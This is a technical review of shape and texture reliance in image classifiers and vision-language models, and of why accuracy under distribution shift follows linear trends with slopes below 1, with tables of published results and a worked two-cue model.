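Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time rather than putting cues in conflict. They used 800 ImageNet photographs, 50 for each of 16 categories. To disrupt global shape, they cut each picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6 × 6 grid disrupted local shape as well. To weaken texture, they used a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but mostly keeps strong edges. Twenty people also classified the pictures, choosing from written class names instead of icons, with an extra button for pictures they couldn't recognize. The table shows how much of their original accuracy people and networks kept.

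| | Global shape disrupted (3 × 3) | Local shape disrupted (6 × 6) | Texture smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a recent CNN | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% |
| Vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% |

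The basic ResNet-50 lost a fifth of its accuracy when the texture was smoothed and nearly three quarters when the image was cut into small pieces and rearranged. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs have no inherent texture bias and rely mainly on local shape. On their reading, the networks in the cue-conflict experiment may have followed local shapes that the style transfer carried over with the texture.

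The large improvement from modern training, with the same architecture, fits what Hermann and colleagues found about augmentation. Some of the improvement may be specific to the test, because modern training often includes pictures with missing or mixed-up regions, which resemble shuffled pictures. Training data also matters. In a separate experiment by Burgert and colleagues, texture smoothing hurt ResNet-50s trained on aerial photographs much more than networks trained on everyday photographs.

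The alterations to shape and texture don't seem equally severe, so comparing their effects may not be fair. Burgert and colleagues measured how much of each property survived. The bilateral filter, at nearly the same setting as in the experiment, left about 52% of the texture, judged by fine detail and local variation in brightness. The 6 × 6 shuffle left only about 18% of the shape, judged by the positions and directions of edges. A network could lose more accuracy from shuffling just because shuffling does more damage.

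Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to correct for this. They point out that moving a picture five pixels to the side greatly lowers its scores for preserved shape, although the object is exactly as recognizable as before. They therefore wanted to measure how much an alteration blurs the differences between categories. Their method has three steps:

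1. A fixed formula, with no neural network involved, describes every picture by the strength of patterns of different sizes in different regions.
2. From the unaltered pictures, a statistical procedure finds the combinations of these measurements that best separate the 16 categories.
3. For each alteration, the program calculates J, the spread between the category averages divided by the spread within categories.

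The result is the Semantic Degradation Index, or SDI:

SDI = 1 − J(altered) / J(original)

For example, if J falls from 2.0 to 0.5, the SDI is 0.75. Jiang and colleagues applied many strengths of Gaussian blur to weaken texture, and of grid distortion, which warps the picture, to weaken shape. At similar SDI values, all five ImageNet-trained CNNs they tested lost more accuracy under blur than under distortion. This reverses the earlier ranking and suggests that the networks rely more on texture than on shape.

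The calibration may not explain the reversal, however, because Jiang and colleagues also used different alterations. Gaussian blur softens outlines as well as surfaces. Burgert and colleagues found that it left 66% of the shape intact, compared with 80% for the bilateral filter. Warping, unlike shuffling, creates no seams and keeps neighboring parts together. Jiang and colleagues also report accuracies for one blur setting and one distortion setting that they hadn't matched by SDI. At these settings, four of the five CNNs still did worse under blur, and the ResNet-50 kept 64% of its accuracy under blur and 72% under distortion. Most of the reversal was therefore present before any calibration.

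The index's measurements may miss information that a network can use, or include information that the network can't. The procedure also fits up to 512 dimensions to only 800 pictures, so the original categories probably look more separate than they are. Jiang and colleagues limit their conclusion to the alterations, models, pictures and measurements they used.

We still don't know whether a standard CNN relies more on texture or on shape, and the question may have no general answer, since every alteration removes a different mixture of the two. Comparing CNNs with people is more informative because both are tested on the same altered pictures. When texture was smoothed, people lost about 2% of their accuracy and the basic ResNet-50 lost about 20%. Some of that gap may reflect the unfamiliar look of smoothed photographs, a problem that also made the silhouette results hard to interpret. But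 the whole pattern is hard to explain unless the network depends on texture in some way that people don't.

### Whether a network encodes shape at all

A network can extract information from a picture that doesn't show in its answers. To measure this information, Hermann and colleagues took AlexNet and ResNet-50 after ordinary ImageNet training, kept them fixed, and trained a simple linear classifier to identify either the shape class or the texture class of cue-conflict images from a hidden layer. Using AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the classifier identified the shape for 77.9% of the images and the texture for 65.6%. Using the corresponding layer of ResNet-50, it identified the shape for 66.2% and the texture for 80.9%. Guessing would be right 6.25% of the time.

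Both networks therefore encode a good deal of shape, even though they usually classify images by texture. Shape was harder to decode from later layers, so the networks seem to discard some of it before the output. This rules out the most extreme version of the texture hypothesis, but it doesn't show what kind of shape the networks encode. A linear classifier could recognize a cat from the form of an ear without any information about where the ear is relative to the rest of the animal.

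Doshi and colleagues designed a test for this kind of overall arrangement. They used an image generator to make sets of 16 square pieces that form one animal, such as a wolf, and can be rearranged to form another, such as an elephant. Both pictures contain the same pieces, so a classifier can tell them apart only by how the pieces fit together. The test has 72 pairs of pictures covering nine kinds of animal, and a model scores a point only if it recognizes both pictures in a pair. Random guessing would get about 1% of the pairs right.

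BagNets scored between 1% and 6%, which confirms that small patches aren't enough, even patches that straddle the joins. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 16.7%, so it gets only a little information from the arrangement. Training on stylized pictures greatly raised networks' shape bias but had little or no effect on this score. Across all 86 models, the correlation between shape bias and this score was 0.64, so a high shape bias is only a rough sign that a model uses an object's overall form.

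### Large vision and vision-language models

Most of these experiments used networks trained on ImageNet alone. Models trained on larger and more varied collections tend to have a higher shape bias, though still lower than people's. A vision-language model answers questions about pictures in words, usually by connecting an image encoder, such as the one in CLIP, to a language model. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) gave many such models the cue-conflict images and a list of the 16 categories. The models' shape biases ranged from 52.9% to 73.8%, compared with about 60% for CLIP alone.

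The move away from texture therefore seems to happen mostly in the image encoder. Adding a language model usually changed the shape bias by only a few points, and not always in the same direction. One version of LLaVA, an open vision-language model, was 4.2 points above its encoder and another was 3.9 points below. Gavrikov and colleagues could also lower the shape bias to 49% or raise it to 72% by changing only the prompt, with little change in accuracy, which means that both shape and texture cues were still available to the language model.

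Language can also influence the encoder during training. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) used language to guide encoders as they trained on a small version of ImageNet. On a new set of conflict images, these encoders followed shape much more often than standard encoders did.

The tests without conflicts give similar results. In the suppression experiment, the CLIP model was the closest to people. On the test by Kim and colleagues, three versions of OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, had a clear shape preference, but only one of them did on the cue-conflict images. The gap was widest on the animal puzzles, where a vision transformer trained with ImageNet labels solved 23.6% of the pairs and SigLIP, a model of the same size trained on images and captions, solved 77.8%, although their accuracies on ImageNet were almost equal (76.4% and 75.0%). Captions aren't necessary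 for a high score, since DINOv2 solved 61.1% after training on 142 million pictures without captions or labels.

Models do worse on a harder test. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, used pictures of scenes whose contents together form a large, abstract shape. People see the shape easily, but ChatGPT-4o found it in 15.2% of the pictures, Gemini 2.0 Flash in 21.2% and Llama 4 Scout in 12.5%, even though the prompt told them to look for it. Two CLIP models scored 15–17%, compared with 8.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50. The chatbots date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do much better.

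The best result, 36.2%, came from a ResNet-50 that Lu and colleagues trained on pictures that started out blurry, pale and low in contrast and gradually became clearer, roughly as a baby's vision does. On other collections of photographs, the same training produced shape biases of 90% and 94%, close to the human level. A ResNet-50 trained on stylized pictures also has a high shape bias but found only 14.3% of the hidden shapes.

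## How steep are the accuracy lines on these test sets?

On the logit scale, the slope is below 1 for ImageNetV2 and for an average of five test sets that includes ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch individually, standard models fall close to a line, but its slope is not well established. The evidence for Stylized-ImageNet is even weaker. Some test sets of ordinary photographs also have shallow slopes, so these are not unique to test sets with missing cues.

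### Standard models on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch

Taori and colleagues plotted their models' accuracy on both sets and drew a baseline for each. The two plots look much alike and follow the same broad pattern as those for new collections of photographs. Most of the models far above the baseline had extra training data or special training.

Miller and colleagues extended these plots to lower accuracies by adding three very weak classifiers: one that copies the label of the most similar training picture, a random forest (a large set of decision trees), and a linear model. All three work directly on the pixels of pictures shrunk to 32 × 32. They fell fairly close to the lines for ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, which had been fitted only to neural networks. The relation is therefore not specific to deep networks. The same extrapolation worked less well on ObjectNet, a set of photographs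 of objects in varied scenes and poses.

Neither discussion states a slope for the two sets. Shi and colleagues do report how well a single logit line fits mixed groups of models. One group combined ImageNet models with models trained on YFCC, and the other combined them with models trained on LAION, a collection of captioned web images. Each group also included models trained on mixtures of its two sources. The table gives R², the share of the variance that the line accounts for.

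| Test set | ImageNet and YFCC models (103) | ImageNet and LAION models (107) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.990 | 0.992 |
| ObjectNet | 0.903 | 0.849 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.928 | 0.281 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.879 | 0.216 |

When the group includes LAION models, accuracy on ImageNet-R differs from the line by an average of 9.2 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points in the YFCC group. How well a line fits the ImageNet-R results therefore depends on which models we plot. For ImageNetV2, the choice of models makes almost no difference.

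### What a slope of 0.76 predicts

The clearest published numbers come from *Interpreting CLIP*, which fitted a line to the baseline models that Taori and colleagues had collected:

logit(average shifted accuracy) = 0.76 · logit(ImageNet accuracy) − 1.49

The correlation is 0.99. The average covers ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A, which contains photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassified them. Only ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch remove or replace cues such as texture and color.

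The next table compares this line with a line of slope 1 that starts from the same point at 76% ImageNet accuracy, roughly that of a ResNet-50. The last column shows how many points of shifted accuracy the line of slope 0.76 adds for one more point on ImageNet.

| ImageNet accuracy | Prediction, slope 0.76 | Prediction, slope 1 | Points gained per ImageNet point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18% | 15% | 0.5 |
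| 76% | 35% | 35% | 0.9 |
| 86% | 47% | 51% | 1.6 |
| 99% | 88% | 94% | 8.0 |

A model that improves from 76% to 86% on ImageNet gains 12 points on the shifted sets, which would look steep on a plot with ordinary percentages. Above about 77%, each further point on ImageNet brings more than one point on the shifted sets.

The line is shallow in terms of odds, because the shift cuts the odds of a correct answer by a larger factor for more accurate models. It divides the odds by 5.9 for a model that is 76% accurate before the shift, by 6.9 for one at 86%, and by 13 for one at 99%. The model at 99% would get 12% of the shifted pictures wrong, twice as many as on a line of slope 1.

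That last prediction needs caution, because 99% is well above the accuracies of the models used to fit the line. Other curves can fit existing models equally well but give different predictions at higher accuracies. *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) fitted two straight segments to the accuracies of 66 ImageNet models on ordinary percentage axes. The R² was 0.997, within 0.0004 of the value for a probit line.

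The 0.76 line predicts accuracy well within the range of existing models. *Interpreting CLIP* also gives accuracies for separate networks trained on ImageNet labels. Those scoring 70%, 75% and 80% on ImageNet averaged 30%, 35% and 41% on the five sets, and the line predicts 30%, 34% and 39%. At the low end, three CLIP-style models trained only on captioned ImageNet photographs scored 25–28% on ImageNet and 9–10% on the shifted sets, almost exactly as the line predicts.

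The average slope of 0.76 may not be the slope for any one of the five sets. ImageNet-A results don't follow a single line. Taori and colleagues found that models weaker than a ResNet-50 score near chance on it, while stronger ones improve drastically, so the plot bends sharply at the ResNet-50. The bend comes from how the pictures were chosen, and the average doesn't show it. The lines for ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch could each be steeper or shallower than 0.76.

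### Shallow slopes on ordinary photographs

If missing cues made a line shallow, test sets that keep all the cues should have slopes near 1. ImageNetV2 comes close, with a logit slope of 0.92, an intercept of −0.49 and an R² of 0.996 in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021). Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) measured probit slopes for ImageNetV2 and several other shifts in *Agreement-on-the-Line*. CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2 are new sets of photographs collected to reproduce CIFAR-10.

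| Shift | Probit slope | Intercept | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet to ImageNetV2 | 0.946 | −0.309 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1 | 0.842 | −0.216 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.2 | 0.768 | −0.287 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-10 to pictures with artificial fog | 0.834 | −0.228 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 to pictures with artificial snow | 0.762 | −0.289 | 0.974 |
| Satellite pictures to later years | 0.952 | −0.163 | 0.998 |

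On the same probit scale, the line for the five-set average has a slope of about 0.78 between 56% and 86% ImageNet accuracy, roughly the range from AlexNet to strong recent networks. The line for CIFAR-10.2 is slightly shallower, although that set consists of ordinary photographs of the same classes as CIFAR-10. A slope below 1 is therefore weak evidence that missing cues are responsible, and any explanation of the slope must also account for CIFAR-10.2.

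The logit lines for ImageNetV2 and the five-set average differ much more in height than in slope. For a model with 76% accuracy on ImageNet, the lines predict 64% on ImageNetV2 and 35% on the five-set average. Most of the accuracy that models lose on the harder sets is already lost at that point, regardless of how the gap changes as they improve.

### How the choice of axes changes the answer

The slope of the ImageNetV2 line also depends on the scale. It is 0.92 in logits but 1.1 in percentage points, because the line rises from 44% to 73% as ImageNet accuracy rises from 57% to 83%.

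The clearest example of how the choice of axes affects the slope comes from outside vision. *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020) compared language models' scores on a standard reading-comprehension test with their scores on four new versions. The slopes were 0.92, 1.02, 1.19 and 1.36 on ordinary axes, and 0.83, 0.89, 0.84 and 0.95 on probit axes. Changing only the axes moved three of the four slopes from above 1 to below 1.

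*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), which introduced ImageNetV2, argues that a probit scale is more natural because accuracies are probabilities. The lines also often fit a little better on the stretched axes. For the fourth question-answering set, R² rose from 0.89 to 0.94. But readers still need the percentages to work out how many more sketches a better model will recognize.

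### Estimating a slope for each set

Accuracies for the same models on ImageNet and on each test set should allow a separate slope estimate for each test set. *Out of Distribution Performance of State of Art Vision Model* (Rahman and Lee, 2023) lists accuracies for 29 CNNs on ImageNet, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and Stylized-ImageNet, but doesn't fit lines to them. The slopes below were calculated for this report from those published figures, using ordinary least squares on the logit scale.

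| Networks included | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 29 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| Without TinyNet | 0.66 | 0.62 | 1.14 |
| Without TinyNet, ConvNeXt and EfficientNetV2 | 0.19 | −0.14 | 0.58 |

These numbers are too unstable to use. TinyNet alone greatly changes every slope. Its ImageNet accuracy is listed as 59.9%, but it does about as well on the renditions and sketches as networks listed at 77%, so the 59.9% probably belongs to a smaller version of the network. ConvNeXt and EfficientNetV2 have by far the highest ImageNet accuracies, at 87–88%, and without them ImageNet accuracy is almost unrelated to accuracy on ImageNet-R. Even in the second row, R² is only 0.39 for ImageNet-R, 0.33 for Stylized-ImageNet and 0.14 for ImageNet-Sketch.

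The ImageNet column seems to be the least reliable. PNASNet's accuracy, for example, is 74.2% in the table but 75.9% in the text. Rahman and Lee also trained only some of the networks and downloaded the rest, which may have been trained on different data. Such errors tend to flatten a fitted line, so the low slopes in the first row shouldn't count as evidence that the true lines are shallow.

A better estimate would need accuracies measured the same way for many networks trained only on ImageNet. Hugging Face's *timm documentation*, which describes a large library of image models, points to public files that could supply them. The files contain each pretrained model's results on ImageNet and on shifted test sets.

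For Stylized-ImageNet, a line would describe only models with standard training. *BiasBed* (2022) reports repeated runs of several methods meant to reduce texture bias. Networks trained on stylized pictures averaged 56% on ImageNet and 53% on Stylized-ImageNet, while networks trained with another method, InfoDrop, averaged 73% and 8%. We can therefore tell very little about a network's accuracy on stylized pictures from its accuracy on photographs unless we also know how it was trained.

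### Class subsets and labels

For ImageNet-R, the horizontal axis can show accuracy on photographs of its 200 classes or on the full ImageNet test. A ResNet-50's odds of a correct answer are 21-fold lower on ImageNet-R than on photographs of those classes, but only 5.6-fold lower than on the full test. The choice of axis mainly changes the line's intercept, but it can also change the slope if improvements on the full test and on the 200 classes differ when measured in logits.

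The 0.76 line uses accuracy on the full ImageNet test. Applying it to the ResNet-50's 92.1% accuracy on the 200 classes would predict 59% instead of the correct 35%. Taori and colleagues used matching classes for ImageNet-R, but they also redrew their main plots, for other test sets, with full ImageNet accuracy on the horizontal axis. Their conclusions held in both versions. This supports the existence of the lines, but slopes and intercepts from different axes still can't be mixed.

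Wrong labels can also move a line. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined ImageNet-Hard, a collection of difficult pictures, and refitted the line for 67 supervised classifiers after correcting the labels. The average effective robustness of 22 models that classify from class names, as CLIP does, rose from −3.7 to +2.1 points. On the half of the set whose labels people corrected, it rose from −12.5 to −8.4. The effect may be quite different in size on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, since people filtered both sets by hand.

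### Two networks that suggest a steep line

Results from Hendrycks and colleagues seem to contradict the idea that ImageNet-R has a shallow line. Going from ResNet-50 to ResNet-152 raises accuracy on photographs of the 200 classes from 92.1% to 93.2%, and accuracy on ImageNet-R from 36.1% to 41.3%. The line between these two models is steep on all three scales, with a slope of 4.7 in raw accuracy, 1.36 in logits and 1.72 in probits.

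But another pair of networks in the same results leads to the opposite conclusion. Adding a form of attention called CBAM to the ResNet-50 raises accuracy on photographs to 93.0%, nearly as high as the larger network's, but raises accuracy on ImageNet-R only to 36.8%, which gives a logit slope of 0.23.

Both pairs are too close together on the horizontal axis to determine a slope. The validation set has 10,000 photographs of the 200 classes, and ResNet-152 recognizes about 110 more of them than ResNet-50. If it had recognized another 40, the slope would have been 0.97.

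ResNet-152 would be close to a shallow line. Taori and colleagues put a ResNet-50 trained on heavily altered pictures 10.2 points above their ImageNet-R line. Hendrycks and colleagues report that this network scores 92.0% on the photographs and 46.8% on ImageNet-R, so the line should pass close to 36.6% at 92.0%. The ordinary ResNet-50 is within a point of that line. With a slope of 0.76 from there, the line would predict 39.7% for ResNet-152, 1.6 points below the actual result. Scatter of that size can make the line between two neighboring networks look steep even when the line through many networks is shallow.

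Larger networks might also have an advantage that their accuracy on photographs doesn't capture, which would explain why ResNet-152 is above the line. *CNS-Bench* (2025), which tests models on pictures with gradually increasing disturbances, found no sign of this. Larger models lost less accuracy on these pictures, but their higher accuracy on the original task accounted for the difference.

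## Why would removing cues flatten the line?

The loss of texture could partly explain why the line flattens. Better classifiers may recognize more photographs partly because they read texture more finely. That doesn't help on a sketch, so their lead over weaker classifiers would shrink. But two published models of the accuracy line give slopes below 1 without distinguishing between cues. A small model with separate shape and texture cues can give a shallow, steep or even falling line, depending on which cue improves as classifiers get better.

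### Pictures that vary more in difficulty

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* describes each picture by a single number, its difficulty τ, and each classifier by another, its skill s. The classifier gets the picture right with probability Φ(s − τ), which is 50% when skill equals difficulty. The difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Averaging over all the pictures gives the classifier's accuracy:

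accuracy = Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )

The probit transformation undoes Φ, so on the probit scale accuracy is a straight-line function of skill. With two test sets, numbered 1 and 2, we can eliminate s and get a line that relates the two accuracies:

probit(accuracy₂) = u · probit(accuracy₁) + v

u = √(σ₁² + 1) / √(σ₂² + 1)

v = (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₂² + 1)

The slope u depends only on how much difficulty varies within each set. If the new pictures are harder on average but their difficulty varies by the same amount, the line drops and its slope stays at 1. If their difficulty varies more, the slope falls below 1, because the same gain in skill raises accuracy less when pictures differ more in difficulty.

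For example, suppose difficulty has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for photographs. A standard deviation of 1.5 for the new pictures gives a slope of 0.78, about the same as the probit slope of the five-set average. If a classifier with 76% accuracy on photographs scores 35% on the new pictures, one with 86% should score 46%. If the weaker classifier still scored 35% but difficulty varied no more than it does for photographs, the stronger one would score 50%.

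Removing cues could well make images vary more in difficulty. A drawing of a banana keeps nearly everything that identifies a banana, while a drawing of a terrier may lose most of what distinguishes its breed from other terriers. But the difficulty scale has no independent definition. If we estimate the spread of difficulty from the classifiers' answers, the model can match any positive slope, so a good match is weak evidence about the cause.

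There is better evidence that difficulty affects the height of the line. ImageNetV2 has three test sets drawn from the same pool of photographs, all with manually checked labels. For each photograph, it records how many online workers selected it as an example of its class.

| How they chose the photographs | Average share of workers who selected each photograph | Average change in accuracy from ImageNet |
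|---|---|---|
| To match ImageNet's selection rates | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Selected by at least 70% of workers | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The most often selected | 93% | +2.1 points |

All three sets produced good straight lines. Choosing less obvious examples of the same classes changed every classifier's accuracy, by up to 14 points, but the pattern stayed linear, much as it would after a change in average difficulty.

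*Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), an earlier paper by the same group, used a simpler model in which every picture is either easy or hard and the two test sets mix them in different proportions. This model gives a straight line on ordinary percentage axes. Both papers present their models as illustrations, and the later one cautions that its model is not "the true explanation".

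### Whether classifiers agree on what is difficult

The difficulty model assumes that all classifiers rank pictures in the same order of difficulty. *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* tested a similar assumption on 66 ImageNet models. For each pair of models, it measured the share of photographs that the weaker model classified correctly and the stronger one got wrong. This share was below 9% for every pair and below 5% for 76% of pairs. If two models with accuracies of 70% and 80% made their mistakes independently, the share would be 14%.

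The paper also proves that this kind of agreement leads to an approximate line if the shift is small enough. The proof considers three models at a time and how often each pattern of right and wrong answers occurs, such as "only the best model is right". Between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, these frequencies fell by at most 31% or rose by at most 38%, apart from a small allowance for rare patterns. If three models start with accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, and each gets everything right that the weaker ones do, then after a shift of this size the middle model can be at most 5.5 points from the line through the other two. If the models made independent mistakes, it could be 16 points away.

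These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Some rare patterns are up to 2.7 times as common in CIFAR-10.1 as in CIFAR-10. That change is too large for a useful guarantee, yet the line is almost perfect. The proof also doesn't predict the slope.

Classifiers that agree on photographs may disagree on sketches. A drawing with a clear outline and misleading hatching may be easy for a classifier that relies on shape and hard for one that relies on texture. No single difficulty score can describe such a drawing. The difficulty model should therefore work best when classifiers rely on similar cues, as standard ImageNet models probably do.

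### A shift that weakens all the information equally

Miller and colleagues derive a line from the data instead of assuming a difficulty for each picture. Their model has two equally common classes, and each picture is a list of d numbers. For one class the numbers scatter around a center m, and for the other around −m, with noise of standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and chooses a class by the sign of the total. If θ is the list of weights and |θ| its length, then

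probit(accuracy) = θ·m / (|θ| σ)

The fraction is the useful signal that the weights pick up, divided by the noise that they pick up. The shift changes both the center and the noise:

m′ = αm + βΔ

σ′ = γσ

Here α is the share of the original signal that survives, γ is the factor by which the noise grows, and Δ is a random direction of length 1, which β scales. Putting these into the accuracy formula gives

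probit(new accuracy) = (α/γ) · probit(original accuracy) + (β/(γσ)) · (θ·Δ/|θ|)

The last term measures how well the classifier's weights happen to line up with the random direction. With many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction fixed beforehand, so this term is close to zero. Theorem 1 in the paper makes this precise. If Δ is independent of the classifier, then with probability at least 1 − δ the classifier's distance from a line of slope α/γ is at most

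(β/(γσ)) · √(2 ln(2/δ) / d)

Miller and colleagues simulated this with d = 100,000, α = 0.7, β = 0.5, γ = 1 and σ = 0.032. The predicted slope is 0.7, and a given classifier should fall within 0.14 probit units of the line with 95% probability, or about five percentage points at most. Nearest-neighbor classifiers and random forests followed the same line in the simulation, although the theorem covers only linear classifiers.

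A weaker signal or more noise is therefore enough to produce a slope below 1. Sketches plausibly have a weaker signal, but so do foggy photographs, and CIFAR-10 classifiers have a shallow line on those too.

The model also predicts that when a shift adds noise, the line holds only if the existing noise grows by the same factor in every direction. An experiment by Miller and colleagues on CIFAR-10 pictures supports this. Adding noise of equal strength in every direction gave a poor linear fit, with an R² of 0.44. Adding noise that varied in the same directions and proportions as the pictures gave an R² of 0.93.

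The model doesn't account for how low the lines for sketches and renditions are. Its line has no intercept, so a classifier that scores 50% before the shift, which is chance with two classes, should stay at 50% after it. The line for the five-set average instead predicts 18%. We can compare the slopes loosely, but we can't fit this two-class model to ImageNet results.

### Why removing a cue is not a random shift

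The theorem assumes that the shift is unrelated to the classifier's weights. Removing a cue makes this assumption less plausible, because training puts weight on whatever separates the classes in the training photographs. If texture separates them well, the classifier gives texture a large weight, and the shift then removes texture.

We can split the center m into a shape part and a texture part, m = m_shape + m_texture. Removing texture subtracts m_texture, so βΔ = −m_texture and α = γ = 1. The term that was close to zero becomes −θ·m_texture/(|θ|σ), which is everything texture contributed to the classifier's accuracy. Adding dimensions doesn't make this term smaller.

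Miller and colleagues simulated an extreme version by pointing the shift directly against one classifier's weights. The shift was only 3% as long as the random one, but it still broke the line, most of all for the targeted classifier. According to the formula, that classifier lost 0.47 probit units, which would turn a predicted accuracy of 76% into 59%. No one designs sketches to defeat a particular network, but a shift that removes a popular cue also points against the weights of every classifier that uses the cue.

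The points can still form a line without independence. If texture supplies the same fraction p of the signal in every classifier, removing it multiplies every probit accuracy by 1 − p, so the points fall exactly on a line with slope 1 − p. If p varies between classifiers, the slope depends on whether p rises or falls as classifiers improve.

### A worked example with two cues

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. Each picture provides one measurement of shape and one of texture. For one class, the shape measurement averages a and the texture measurement averages b, and for the other class they average −a and −b. Both measurements have independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. A linear classifier gives them the weights w_s and w_t, and |w| is √(w_s² + w_t²). Its accuracy on photographs is

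probit(before) = (w_s a + w_t b) / |w|

Removing texture sets its average to zero but leaves the noise, so that

probit(after) = w_s a / |w|

The best weights for photographs are proportional to the strengths of the cues, so we can set w_s = a and w_t = b. With a = 1 and b = 2, texture supplies four fifths of the signal. Removing it lowers probit accuracy from 2.24 to 0.45, which means accuracy falls from 99% to 67%, where chance is 50%.

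To get a slope, we need a second classifier that is better or worse than the first. The table compares three ways a classifier could improve, using the best weights for photographs in each case.

| What improves | Probit accuracy on photographs | Probit accuracy without texture | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cues double (a from 0.5 to 1, b from 1 to 2) | 1.12 → 2.24 | 0.22 → 0.45 | 0.2 |
| Only texture (b from 1 to 2, with a = 1) | 1.41 → 2.24 | 0.71 → 0.45 | −0.3 |
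| Only shape (a from 1 to 2, with b = 2) | 2.24 → 2.83 | 0.45 → 1.41 | 1.6 |

When only texture improves, accuracy without texture falls from 76% to 67%. The classifier measures shape as well as before but gives it less weight, and the texture measurement adds more noise to the total. When only shape improves, the line is steep because the remaining cue becomes stronger and gets more weight. All three classifiers lose the same cue, so removing texture doesn't by itself determine the slope.

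The slope is intermediate when classifiers improve at using both shape and texture. For small gains starting from a = 1 and b = 2, the slope is 0.8 if shape gains twice as much strength as texture, and 1 if it gains three times as much. The measured slope of 0.78 is therefore compatible with classifiers that depend heavily on texture, as long as their use of shape improves faster than their use of texture.

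The line with a slope of 0.2 also describes classifiers that differ only in how much weight they put on useless measurements. This weight adds noise but no signal, so it shrinks both probit accuracies by the same factor. A classifier trained on fewer pictures would plausibly put more weight on useless measurements, which fits the finding that networks trained on part of the usual training set stay on the baseline.

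A classifier can move off the line if its cue weights change. Suppose a = 1 and b = 2 as before, but the classifier weights shape and texture equally. Its probit accuracy is 2.12 on photographs and 0.71 without texture. The line with a slope of 0.2 predicts 66% accuracy without texture, and the classifier scores 76%, so its effective robustness is 10 percentage points. Its relative robustness is 9 points, because the classifier with the best weights for photographs scored 67% without texture. Equal weighting lowers accuracy on photographs by less than half a point. Ignoring texture altogether raises accuracy without texture to 84%, but accuracy on photographs also drops to 84%.

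These results depend on the texture measurement staying noisy after the cue is removed. This is a reasonable assumption for a stylized photograph, whose texture comes from a random painting, or for a drawing with hatching, but a silhouette has no texture. If the measurement were zero for every silhouette, it would add neither signal nor noise, and the classifier would score 84% whatever weight it gave to texture. Real networks do much worse than people on silhouettes, perhaps because a blank surface produces unusual internal values instead of neutral ones. The model leaves out this effect and any interaction between shape and texture.

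### Which cues improve in real models

On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, standard classifiers with higher ImageNet accuracy tend to score higher. If the two-cue model is roughly right, these classifiers must be better at using not just texture but also cues that survive in renditions, such as outlines, the shapes of parts or, in ImageNet-R, color.

We can't use shape bias to measure how fast this happened, because a classifier can become much better at recognizing sketches while its shape bias stays the same or falls slightly. In the two-cue model, we can make a cue-conflict image by giving shape its average value for one class and texture its average value for the other. The classifier with a = 1 and b = 2 follows the shape 9.0% of the time. If a rises to 1.5 and b to 2.5, it follows the shape 8.5% of the time, but its accuracy without texture rises from 67% to 78%.

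A direct test would measure how well each baseline model classifies images by shape alone and by texture alone, then check whether the relative gains predict the slope for sketches. Kim and colleagues' single-cue pictures could be a starting point, although they cover only 20 classes.

Cues may also help explain the shallow line for CIFAR-10.2. Miller and colleagues took networks trained on ImageNet and used them, without further training, to classify CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2 pictures. These networks formed a different line, closer to the diagonal but still below it. Part of the usual drop therefore seems to come from training on CIFAR-10, which may teach a network cues that work less well on the new photographs. Networks that never trained on CIFAR-10 still show the rest of the drop, so the new pictures also seem to be harder for networks in general. New photographs of the same kinds of objects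 can thus weaken some of the cues a classifier learned, even when no one intended to remove any.

### Conditions for leaving the line

Some ways of leaving the line are useless in practice. If a model scores 76% on ImageNet and 35% on the five-set average, and we replace a random half of its answers with random guesses, both scores fall by about half, to 38% and 17.5%. The line predicts only 13.5% at 38% ImageNet accuracy, so the damaged model appears to have gained four points of effective robustness. Miller and colleagues point out that this can be done with any line that is straight only on a stretched scale, because mixing in random answers moves a model along a straight line when accuracy is plotted in plain percentages.

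Extra training data can move a model above the line for a better reason. In the theorem, a classifier trained only on the original data can't contain any information about the direction of the shift, but one also trained on related data can. Miller and colleagues simulated this by adding 0, 50 or 100 examples from a third source that resembled the shifted data. Adding more examples raised accuracy on the shifted data and lowered it on the original data. For each amount, the classifiers fell roughly on a separate line.

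*Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* describes two other possibilities. A new model may succeed on kinds of pictures that are much more common in the shifted set, or it may make different mistakes from earlier models. The paper suggests the second explanation for CLIP, but only as a guess.

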